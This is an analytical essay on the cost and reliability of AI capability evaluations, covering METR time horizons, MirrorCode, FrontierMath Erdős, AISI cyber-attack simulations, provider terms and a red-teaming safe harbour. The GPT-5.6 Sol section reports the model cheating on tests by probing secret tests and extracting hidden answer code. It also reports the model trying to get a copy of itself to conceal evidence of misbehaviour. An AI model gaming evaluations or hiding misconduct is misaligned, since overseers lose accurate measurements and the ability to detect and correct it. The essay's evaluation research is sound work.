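The tests designed by AI ranked models fairly well but barely reproduced their scores, and the shortened agent benchmarks had the same weakness. A score means little without reference to the tasks that produced it. The nonprofit METR tries to solve this problem by measuring ability in hours. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. The unit is easy to understand, but establishing it requires paying skilled people to do the tasks.

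### From timed people to a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest, such as picking out the shell script from a list of four files, take a few seconds, and the hardest take up to 30 hours. A program grades every task.

METR first times people attempting each task in the same computing environment as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives less weight to one very slow attempt than an ordinary average would. If three engineers need two, four and eight hours, the task counts as four hours long.

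Next, an agent attempts each task several times, and METR records each run as a success or a failure. The original study used about eight runs per task, and METR now uses six. METR then fits a curve to the results. For a task of length *t*, the agent's chance of success is

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β)

where *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half, so METR can read the horizon straight off the curve.

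If β is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one. Real agents come close to this. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon for 80% success was four to six times shorter than the horizon for 50%.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time the tasks take people, and agents usually finish several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks of that length, and an agent's chance on a particular task may be higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a web page that tracks new results, gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

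Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They were more confident in this trend than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts all models' horizons in the same direction.

### The price of a human baseline

The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR's staff timed the tasks that last only seconds, so outside contractors must have worked nearly all of those hours. The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Even so, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer tasks succeeded, so METR needed almost nine hours of work for each success.

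METR's *Contractor Software Engineers*, a job notice from around the start of 2025, offers $100 an hour, the same rate assumed for specialists in the estimates above. At that rate, the 2,529 hours would have cost about $253,000 before bonuses. The true figure may differ because METR may have hired some of the contractors before the recent pay rise mentioned in the notice.

Running a model costs much less than collecting the human baseline. METR describes an evaluation as about 1,000 runs. If each run cost $20, more than ten times the average on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, the total would be $20,000, and METR could evaluate a dozen models for the price of the human baseline. METR can also reuse the human times for later models, so the baseline's cost per model falls as long as the tasks are hard enough to measure new ones.

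However, paying for human baselines doesn't settle what the times mean, because they depend on who does the task. Kwa and colleagues had contractors fix issues in METR's own code and compared their times with the maintainers'. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One bug took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. The agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, so METR advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours.

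Another problem is that contractors often failed more than half of their attempts at the longest tasks, and METR averages only the successful times. If one fast engineer finishes a task in three hours and four others give up, the task counts as three hours long. Kwa and colleagues think they may therefore have underestimated the length of these tasks, and with it the models' time horizons.

The pay scheme contributed to the failures, because a contractor who was stuck could expect to earn more by giving up and starting another task. Although METR paid contractors to spend up to eight hours on a task, Kwa and colleagues estimated the contractors' time horizon at about 1.5 hours, using the same method as for models. They considered this estimate artificially low.

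### A reanalysis from public data

METR publishes its results, so outsiders can examine its statistics without paying for any of this. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), of Berkeley's statistics department, did so in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, using data on 228 tasks and 26 models. METR's curve assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian fitted curves without this assumption and found that tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

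Nguyen and Fithian's curves also predicted results on unseen groups of tasks better than a method METR had tried, on all 12 measures they used. The gains came largely from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, a range the leading models passed long ago. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

Their analysis also shows that METR gains little from repeating runs. In 83% of cases, a model either passed every run of a task or failed every run, compared with about 60% if the runs had been independent. New tasks would be more informative, but each one needs a human completion time. For 29% of the existing tasks, METR already relies on an expert's estimate because it lacks enough valid human attempts.

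### Too few long tasks

Long tasks are far more likely than short ones to lack a measured human time. In January 2026, METR (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, increasing the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the other 26. In the old suite, it had measured times for six of the 14 long tasks.

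The extra tasks made the horizon estimates more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. That still left a range of about 3 to 12 hours around an estimate of 5 hours 20 minutes. When METR changed the tasks and reran the models, the estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4.

In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated, meaning that leading models could already do almost everything in it. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a mistake in its statistical model had lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The estimates for older models changed less because their horizons fell in the middle of the range of tasks and depended less on the exact shape of the fitted curve.

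In May, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to a report by The Decoder summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR now warns on its tracking page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose an evaluator has five 16-hour tasks and knows that β is 1. An agent's estimated horizon is 10.7 hours if it solves two of them, 24 hours if it solves three, and 64 hours if it solves four. METR's real estimates are steadier because they also use shorter tasks. But once a model solves nearly all of the shorter tasks, they can show only that its horizon is long.

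### What 20 longer tasks would cost

METR could extend the range of its measurements by adding longer tasks. If it added 20 tasks of 40 hours each and had three people attempt each one, that would take 2,400 hours, nearly as many as the entire original baseline.

According to the job notice, contractors earn an hourly wage, and each person who completes a task also earns $50 for every hour the task takes people on average. The fastest earns another $100 for each of those hours, and if nobody completes the task, the contractors share this second bonus.

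| Outcome | Wages | Bonuses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three attempts at each task fail | $240,000 | $80,000 | $320,000 |
| All three attempts at each task succeed | $240,000 | $200,000 | $440,000 |
| METR needs six attempts at each task to get three successes | $480,000 | $200,000 | $680,000 |

The last row is the most realistic if people succeed about half the time, as they did on the original longer tasks. These figures assume that failed attempts also last 40 hours. They leave out the cost of writing the tasks, building the graders, recruiting people and checking recordings of their work for cheating.

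A university could pay this from a grant of the size that Open Philanthropy offered for evaluation research. Finding the people might be harder, since each attempt takes a skilled engineer a full working week. METR's notice also forbids the use of language models. Engineers used to AI help may now be slower without it than engineers were in 2025, so new human times might not be comparable with the old ones.

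Twenty tasks would still give an imprecise estimate. If an agent solved 10 of them, its success rate would have a 95% interval of about 28% to 72%. With β at 1, that corresponds to a horizon of 16 to 102 hours.

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had good access but too few suitable tasks. Few university groups could expect as much access and help as METR describes. According to METR, OpenAI supplied API access to the final model and to a "railfree" version, presumably one with fewer safeguards. METR could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before an answer. OpenAI added a guide to setting up OpenAI's own coding scaffold and answered questions about the main claims in a risk report.

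GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same simple scaffold. METR counts exploiting a bug in the test or using a method the task forbids as cheating. In one case, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to learn about the task's secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs:

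| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting the cheating runs as failures gives the model no credit for tasks it might have solved honestly, while counting them as successes credits it with tasks it might have been unable to solve. Without the cheating, each of these runs would have ended in an honest success or failure, so the horizon would probably have been between 11.3 and 270 hours, a 24-fold range.

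Excluding the runs avoided guessing but left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, and more access to the model would not have changed that. It needed tasks without loopholes, and enough long tasks that losing a few would not change the result. In January it had already removed or rewritten some tasks because models could exploit them. Repairing the rest would take more engineering and then another round of runs. METR also thinks prompts and task wording can affect how often a model cheats, so some of the cheating may reflect how METR set up the test.

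METR nevertheless concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models in software and research. It judged that the model could not fully automate AI research and had not reached the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework. Because its own measurement had failed, METR relied on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. The conclusion is plausible but less independent than a measurement by METR would have been.

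Access was more useful for learning how the model behaved. OpenAI told METR about incidents during its own use of the model, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had noticed and reported these incidents, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But METR added that a future model with fewer visible faults might be more worrying, because it might have learned to avoid detection. METR wrote that evaluators could not rule this out with an ordinary pre-release test, because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

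### OpenAI's right of review

METR did this work under what it called a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI had shared sensitive information, so its communications and legal staff had to review and approve METR's post before publication.

In a footnote to the post, METR says it had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material but would not approve conclusions about safety or risk. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, or lead to any other change it considered a problem. It was also free to publish any part of the evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public.

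However, OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight or accountability. It still supports such arrangements as a way to try out third-party evaluation, and considers it reasonable for developers to check that a report doesn't accidentally reveal their secrets.

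METR's candour makes the report more credible, and a company trying to hide bad news probably wouldn't have wanted readers to see the cheating results. But the right to block publication matters even if OpenAI never used it, because readers see only the reports that a developer approved and cannot know whether an evaluator withheld or softened a conclusion in another case. The restriction also covers evidence that evaluators can get only through the developer, such as details of internal incidents. A university group that signed the same terms could publish its results from the public model, but might not be able to publish the part of the study that outsiders could not repeat.

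### MirrorCode and estimated human times

METR's public chart of time horizons seems to have stopped in May. Nguyen and Fithian, writing in October 2026, describe it as ending with Claude Mythos. They think the method would be hard to extend beyond 30-hour tasks, and see no guarantee that task difficulty would keep rising in the same way with the time humans take.

The closest thing to a longer test is MirrorCode, which METR funded and developed with Epoch AI (Rein, *MirrorCode*, 2026). The two organisations published early results in April, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced the full benchmark in June. An agent has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code, using the documentation and a working copy that it can run on any input. The designers can make the test harder by choosing a larger program, and a grader can check the result by comparing outputs.

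MirrorCode has 25 target programs. Epoch AI has released 22 of them, each in six programming languages, and kept three private. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 56%, and that every model failed the most complex tasks. The 19-day run cost $2,600.

One of the programs Opus 4.7 rebuilt was gotree, a biology toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI reports that the rebuild took 14 hours and cost $251, and believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. At $100 an hour and 40 hours a week, paying one engineer to do the task and measure the actual time would cost between $8,000 and $68,000, or about 30 to 270 times as much as the model's run.

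MirrorCode's developers did not pay for human baselines. On Epoch AI's podcast, Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who led the project, said that the human times were guesses not based on data. He called his own estimate of several weeks for a program of similar size "extremely speculative". MirrorCode can show which programs a model can rebuild, but it can't yet extend METR's chart with measured human times.

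Rebuilding these programs also differs from most software work. The agent can check every detail of what it has to build, whereas an engineer often has to work out what a customer wants. Because the original programs are open source, models may have seen their code in training. Epoch AI screened for memorisation and found that models rebuilt several programs they showed no sign of having memorised, and failed to rebuild some that they showed signs of having memorised. It concluded that memorisation didn't dominate the results but could not rule out some effect.

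Even without human baselines, the project was short of engineers. Adamczewski said he was the main person on it with much engineering experience, and three full-time engineers would have made it much faster. He guessed that AI had roughly doubled his speed.

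## FrontierMath Erdős and scores that depend on spending

MirrorCode's 19-day run cost $2,600, and few evaluators could let every agent work for that long. Evaluators usually set a limit on time, tokens or money, and an agent that reaches the limit fails the task, so its score depends partly on how much the evaluator was willing to spend.

### Two open problems or five

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom runs a website that catalogues them, and 652 were still open in August 2026. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) is a benchmark of 68 of these conjectures, which Bloom chose for being difficult and interesting. A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

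An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This makes grading almost free, whereas First Proof, another test of research mathematics, needed thirty expert referees to judge 39 submissions. But the agent spends part of its budget translating its argument into Lean. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an OpenAI model's 18-page proof, which ran to 1.2 million lines in Lean.

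Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

With that limit, testing one model can cost at most $20,400 (68 × $300), and testing five can cost at most $102,000. The actual cost will usually be close to the maximum, because an agent stops early only if it finds a proof.

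Astra's run exceeded its intended spending limit. OpenAI had not yet published the model's prices, so the software calculated costs at GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, which were about half as high. Attempts that appeared to stop at $300 actually cost $545 to $572. That implies a total of $36,000 to $38,000, although Adamczewski and Bloom put it at roughly $20,000, about what the intended limit would have allowed.

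They corrected the score by counting only solutions that cost $300 or less at the true prices. This excluded a third solution, which had cost $405. Because the attempts ran past the intended limit, the same run also shows what other limits would have produced:

| Limit per conjecture | Solved by Astra | Most a run could cost |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | 0 | $13,600 |
| $300 | 2 | $20,400 |
| $500 | 3 | $34,000 |

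These counts are approximate because the agent could see how much money it had left and paced its work to match. When it had actually spent $300, the display still showed about $140 remaining. An agent that knew the true figure might have worked differently.

Epoch AI gave Astra further attempts with larger budgets and varied setups. Across all attempts, which cost more than $220,000, the model solved five of the conjectures at least once.

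| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

The $300 run measures how many of these problems a model solves in one attempt within a fixed spending limit. Other models had the same limit, so their scores are comparable. Astra's larger total of five includes solutions from extra attempts, and it measures whether Astra can solve a given problem at all. Comparing that total with the other models' zero would be unfair, because those models had no extra attempts.

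The extra attempts make the original comparison more convincing. Two solutions against none is weak evidence by itself, because if two solutions were split at random between Astra and an equally able model, Astra would get both a quarter of the time. But Astra solved problems 74 and 126 in every further attempt, always for less than $300, and each of the other four models had failed at both, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

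The failures are harder to interpret. Adamczewski and Bloom report that all 172 completed attempts on 56 of the remaining conjectures failed, with two to five attempts on each. If Astra had a one-in-three chance of solving one of those problems on each attempt, three attempts would still all fail about 30% of the time.

Failures also account for nearly all of the cost. The cheapest successful attempts at the five problems add up to $1,586, less than 1% of what Epoch AI spent. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's statement, made when it announced the solutions in August, that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000. If that figure leaves out failed attempts, an outsider who used it to plan a similar study could quickly run out of money.

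By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. September's score of 3% was accurate for a $300 attempt with the models tested then, but it gave little indication of what a developer would achieve within two months.

### A limit of $1 per task

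A low spending limit can also change which model ranks first. In AlgoTune, models try to make 154 programs run faster without changing their output. According to Epoch AI, a model repeatedly edits and times its code within a fixed budget for each task. That budget is $1, and it has reportedly caused weaker models to rank above stronger ones.

Expensive models are at a disadvantage because $1 buys them fewer steps. Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions and each step adds 1,000 tokens, of which the model writes 400. At $10 per million tokens read and $50 per million written, with no discount for resent text, $1 pays for 11 steps. At a tenth of those prices, it pays for 41. The more expensive model may write better code at each step and still score lower because it has fewer steps to test and improve that code.

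AlgoTune adds to the penalty by averaging speed-ups with a harmonic mean, which gives most weight to the smallest ones. A model that makes one program four times as fast and leaves another unchanged scores 1.6, while an ordinary average would give it 2.5. Running out of money on a few tasks can therefore erase much of a model's lead on the others.

The ranking is still useful to someone who has $1 to spend on each program. That limit also makes the test affordable, since a full run costs no more than $154 in model use. But the ranking is a bad guide to which model could write the fastest code. Finding that out requires paying for longer attempts.

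### Ten attempts at a simulated attack

Limits are a harder problem for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, because some of its attempts are very long. One of its tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's computer network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. The network has no active defenders, so success doesn't show that a model could attack a well-protected company.

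AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 for attempts limited to 100 million tokens each. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* adds results from May, including some from a second simulation called Cooling Tower.

| Model | Simulation | Completed attempts | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The Last Ones | 0 of 10 | 16 of 32 |
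| Claude Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 22 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | Not given |

Ten attempts are enough to show that a model can finish the simulation, but too few to measure how often it will. For three successes in ten, the 95% interval runs from 7% to 65%, and for six it runs from 26% to 88%. The newer version of Mythos Preview may therefore be no more reliable than the older one. Counting steps helps, because an attempt that ends at step 22 still gives some information about the model's ability.

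AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, so an evaluation with a smaller budget would have missed the successes. An earlier study of seven models, *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and that performance was still rising at 100 million.

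AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports an average cost of about $10 per attempt on shorter security tasks with a limit of 50 million tokens, and a maximum below $60. Many university groups could afford ten attempts at a similar price per token. Building a realistic network, keeping it stable through such long attempts and getting permission to run the test would be harder than paying for the tokens.

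AISI sometimes chooses a low limit on purpose. When it estimates time horizons in cybersecurity, it allows only 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can compare new models with old ones. Without that limit, the latest models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon for them. But the limit also makes the estimates much too low. AISI found that raising it to 50 million tokens increased the leading models' horizon for 80% success from about 2 hours to 14, and made the trend over the past year about 60% steeper.

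### Why the same test gets cheaper while the best models cost more

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) estimates how the cost of running a benchmark changed over time for models with the same score. It combines token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 with the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 each year.

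Over the same period, the cost of running the best available model on those benchmarks rose by a factor of 3 to 18 each year. Both trends can hold because better scores required much more computing. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, the price of inference falls tenfold, but a slightly higher score needs a hundred times as much inference. The new record therefore costs ten times as much to reach as the old one did.

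Neither range is precise. For competition mathematics, the estimated annual fall was 11.7-fold, with a 90% interval from 5.3 to 25.9. For SWE-bench Verified, it was 4.7-fold, but the interval included both a 32-fold fall and a small rise. Only five to seven models on each benchmark set records during the period, so there is little data for estimating the upward trend. The study did not cover most agent benchmarks.

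Under a fixed spending limit, a change in token prices can look like a change in a model's ability. The maximum cost of FrontierMath Erdős will stay at $20,400 per model, but the number of tokens each agent gets for $300 will change. Willison reports that GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, so the same limit now buys 25% more tokens. If the newer model scores higher, some of the improvement may come from the lower price. Evaluators can separate the effect of price from other improvements by reporting tokens as well as dollars, as the Holistic Agent Leaderboard does.

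### What an evaluator loses by waiting

An evaluator who cannot afford a test today could run it later. If the price of an ability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a test that costs *C* fits into a budget of *b* after

ln(*C*/*b*) / ln(*r*)

years. At the rates Gundlach's team estimated, work on the scale of Epoch AI's $220,000 of attempts would cost $20,000 in 12 to 18 months.

By then, as Cottier warned, the ability will be cheaper for everyone else too. If nobody pays for a thorough test while the ability is new and expensive, society has less time to prepare before it spreads.

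Users can afford to use an ability well before evaluators can afford to measure it. A user who wants to solve one problem pays for one attempt, perhaps $300, while an evaluator who wants a success rate pays for attempts at all 68 problems. If both have the same budget and prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year, the user can afford the attempt about 1.8 to 2.6 years before the evaluator can afford the test. The gap would be wider if the evaluator repeated each attempt.

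The test can also lose its value while the evaluator waits. Once someone publishes a proof of an Erdős conjecture, later models may learn it from their training data. Epoch AI can remove solved problems when it compares those models, but removing them would have reduced the set from 68 problems to 51 in the benchmark's first two or three months.

Waiting does little harm when researchers are studying models that people already use. A university could test whether last year's model is reliable enough for a hospital or a tax office, and the result would still matter to anyone relying on that model. Delay is harmful when the research is meant to warn people about a new ability, such as carrying out a cyberattack without help.

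### When cheaper runs can predict expensive ones

Outsiders could plot the score against the budget and extend the curve beyond what they can afford. If the logs record how much each agent had spent when it succeeded, the evaluator can calculate the score for every smaller limit at no extra cost, as the Erdős run showed. This works best if the agents don't know their limit, since they may otherwise plan their work around it.

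Extending the curve requires an assumption about its shape. On AISI's security tasks, each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. With a budget of *B* tokens, that gives

score = *a* + *b* log₂(*B*)

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. If a model scores 30% at one million tokens, 35% at two million, 40% at four million and 45% at eight million, the formula predicts 60% at 64 million. An evaluator who stopped at eight million would spend at most an eighth as much per attempt as one who tested the prediction.

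Predicting a score at a larger budget from results at smaller ones is reasonable if the evaluator has seen many successes, the gains have been steady over several doublings of the budget, and the larger budget is not far beyond the tested range. The prediction is more reliable if the same formula held for a similar model that was run at the larger budget. The score cannot exceed 100%, so the gain from each doubling must eventually shrink.

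An evaluator can't extrapolate from a run with no successes. With a limit of $200 per conjecture, Astra's curve on FrontierMath Erdős would have been flat at zero, like those of the four models that solved nothing at $300. Nobody could have predicted from it that two solutions would appear before $250. An evaluator who counted only completed attempts on The Last Ones and stopped at ten million tokens would have the same problem.

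McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on five benchmarks with token limits 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. Newer models generally gained more from large budgets, so estimates based on older models would probably understate how much newer models' scores rise with spending. The main experiment ran each of the six models ten times on 398 tasks. This required 23,880 attempts, more than the whole Holistic Agent Leaderboard.

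McFadyen and colleagues warn that a time limit, a cap on the number of steps or poor handling of a long record can flatten the curve even when the model has not reached its limit. Allowing models to submit several answers improved performance on every benchmark in the main experiment. Telling them whether each answer was correct helped most on benchmarks where they could use the feedback to keep searching. A curve is therefore specific to one way of running the test, and another scaffold or further training could raise it.

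Repeated attempts create a different problem for prediction. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in *k* independent attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

Suppose a model tries each of 100 problems once and solves ten. That result doesn't show how many it would solve with ten attempts at each. It would solve about 65 if it had a 10% chance on every problem, but still only ten if it always solved the same ten and never the others.

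A second attempt at each problem would distinguish those two cases, but not every possible pattern. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that *n* attempts per problem determine only the averages of *p*, *p*² and so on up to *p*^*n* across the problems. The success rate after more than *n* attempts also depends on higher powers, so the data are consistent with a range of values for it. Adding more problems with the same number of attempts doesn't fix this.

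Evaluators can narrow the range by assuming a particular spread of difficulty, but they need expensive runs to check the assumption. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) uses up to about 100 attempts per problem to predict success over as many as 1,000, and checks its predictions with 10,000 attempts per problem. At $300 an attempt, that check would cost $3 million for one Erdős problem.

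AISI still lists predicting expensive results from cheaper runs as an open question. Until someone tests a prediction method on long agent tasks, an outsider's curve of score against spending can support a claim that a model reached some level of ability within the budget tested. If the curve is below that level but still rising when the budget runs out, it can justify asking a better-funded group to continue the test, but it cannot show that the model would fail with more money.

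## Providers' terms of service and the proposal for a safe harbour

Even an evaluator who can afford long agent runs can test a closed model only while its provider allows her to. Using the API means accepting terms that the provider wrote mainly for businesses building products. Some clauses that let the provider stop misuse also restrict research into how easily people could misuse the model.

### What an API customer agrees to

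In the May 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI forbids customers to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations". That rules out much red teaming, in which testers imitate people who want to misuse a system. Customers also may not get around rate limits or transfer API keys, so a group can't speed up a large agent test by borrowing another lab's key.

OpenAI introduced a newer version of its terms on 1 January 2026. According to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms, this version has similar rules on suspension and changes to the service. OpenAI's consumer terms from the same date repeat the ban on bypassing safety mitigations.

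OpenAI's customers may not use its models' outputs to develop competing models. The May 2025 agreement makes an exception for models that classify or organise data, as long as the customer doesn't distribute them. A university could train a small model on OpenAI's outputs to grade answers, but if it published the grader so that others could check its scores, it would lose the exception and might have to argue that the grader doesn't compete with OpenAI. Anthropic's commercial customers need its approval to build a competing AI product or train rival models, according to ConductAtlas' *Use Restrictions and Competing Products*. Neither restriction should stop someone who only wants to measure a model.

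Customers own the outputs they receive from OpenAI, which makes publishing results easier. But a "No Publicity" clause bars each side from using the other's name on its website or in its media without written permission. Read literally, that would cover any leaderboard that names OpenAI. The clause seems aimed at marketing, though, and OpenAI donated credits to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which ranks its models. OpenAI also has a separate policy on publication and research access.

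OpenAI may suspend a customer who breaks the agreement, or whose use "could reasonably result in a security risk". Many tests of hacking ability could fit that description. OpenAI promises reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and to restore access once the customer has fixed the problem. According to an automated summary by ConductAtlas, Anthropic can suspend access over violations, security risks, legal restrictions or changes by its own suppliers, and accepts no liability for the customer's losses.

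A provider can also change a model halfway through a study, and evaluators have already encountered this as a technical problem. If OpenAI makes its service materially worse, a customer has five business days to give 30 days' notice of termination, but leaving doesn't help an evaluator who has run half her tasks on the old model. In the May 2025 agreement, the right to terminate doesn't cover changes to previews, which OpenAI may make at any time without notice.

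Researchers who violate OpenAI's terms take a financial risk that is easy to overlook. Normally neither OpenAI nor its customer can claim indirect losses, such as lost profits, from the other. The May 2025 agreement removes this protection from a customer who violates its list of restrictions, which includes a ban on bypassing safeguards. If a third party sues OpenAI over use that violated the agreement, the customer must also pay OpenAI's costs and damages, with no upper limit. A university whose agent damaged someone else's server during a prohibited test could owe far more than it had spent on tokens.

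### Suspended accounts and deterred research

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) argued that such terms were discouraging legitimate research. Its 23 authors included academics, lawyers and people who had tested AI systems. They found that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection and Midjourney all prohibited many common methods of finding flaws in models.

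"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" mentions researchers whose accounts OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection or Midjourney had suspended during public-interest research. It withholds most details to protect them, but describes one case. The artist Reid Southen, who co-wrote the paper, had found that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted images, and the company repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation. Suspensions without refunds can soon cost hundreds of dollars, and a banned researcher may be unable to open another account with the same credit card or email address.

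The evidence that research was deterred came from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. Some researchers waited to see what happened to the first person who tried a test, then copied that person's methods. Others chose milder tests, such as studying text instead of images, or shared their findings only with close contacts. Researchers also concentrated on models from Meta and OpenAI. Meta's Llama models were popular partly because researchers could download and test them without risking their accounts.

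This evidence shows that the problem existed, but not how common it was. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that they heard only from people who had chosen to do safety research, so they missed anyone the terms had deterred entirely. But people with bad experiences also have more reason to join a campaign for protection. Longpre and colleagues also report that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely, which may have reassured researchers but gave them no protection they could rely on.

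### A legal and a technical safe harbour

Longpre and colleagues released the paper with an open letter asking companies for two voluntary commitments. One is a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue people who test its models in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. The promise is useful because, in the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows civil lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows them over getting around technical protections. OpenAI had already claimed, in its copyright dispute with the *New York Times*, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

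The legal promise can't protect a researcher from criminal charges, for example for generating images that are illegal to create, so Longpre and colleagues want governments to provide protection there. The promise also helps little if the company alone decides who acted in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic did under their policies for security researchers at the time. The proposal would let a researcher justify her conduct in court afterwards.

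A lawsuit is rare, but a provider can close an account in seconds. Longpre and colleagues therefore also proposed a technical safe harbour, under which companies would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. They suggested two ways to do this:

- Universities, nonprofits or public bodies could approve researchers before testing begins. Each organisation would have its own API keys, so the provider could trace misuse to it.
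- Companies could review suspensions after they happen, using published criteria and deadlines, and give reasons for their decisions.

In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the policy, report flaws promptly and avoid harming users. They would normally keep a flaw confidential for up to 90 days and stop testing if they came across private data.

Before the proposal was published, an early draft led OpenAI to extend its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though Longpre and colleagues found the scope unclear. OpenAI's *Terms & policies* still lists a disclosure policy that defines good faith. The May 2025 API agreement overrides OpenAI's usage and publication policies wherever they conflict, so a permission that appears only in one of those policies might not protect a customer who breaks the agreement. Longpre and colleagues'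 draft wording avoids this problem by having the company expressly waive any terms that would prohibit the research.

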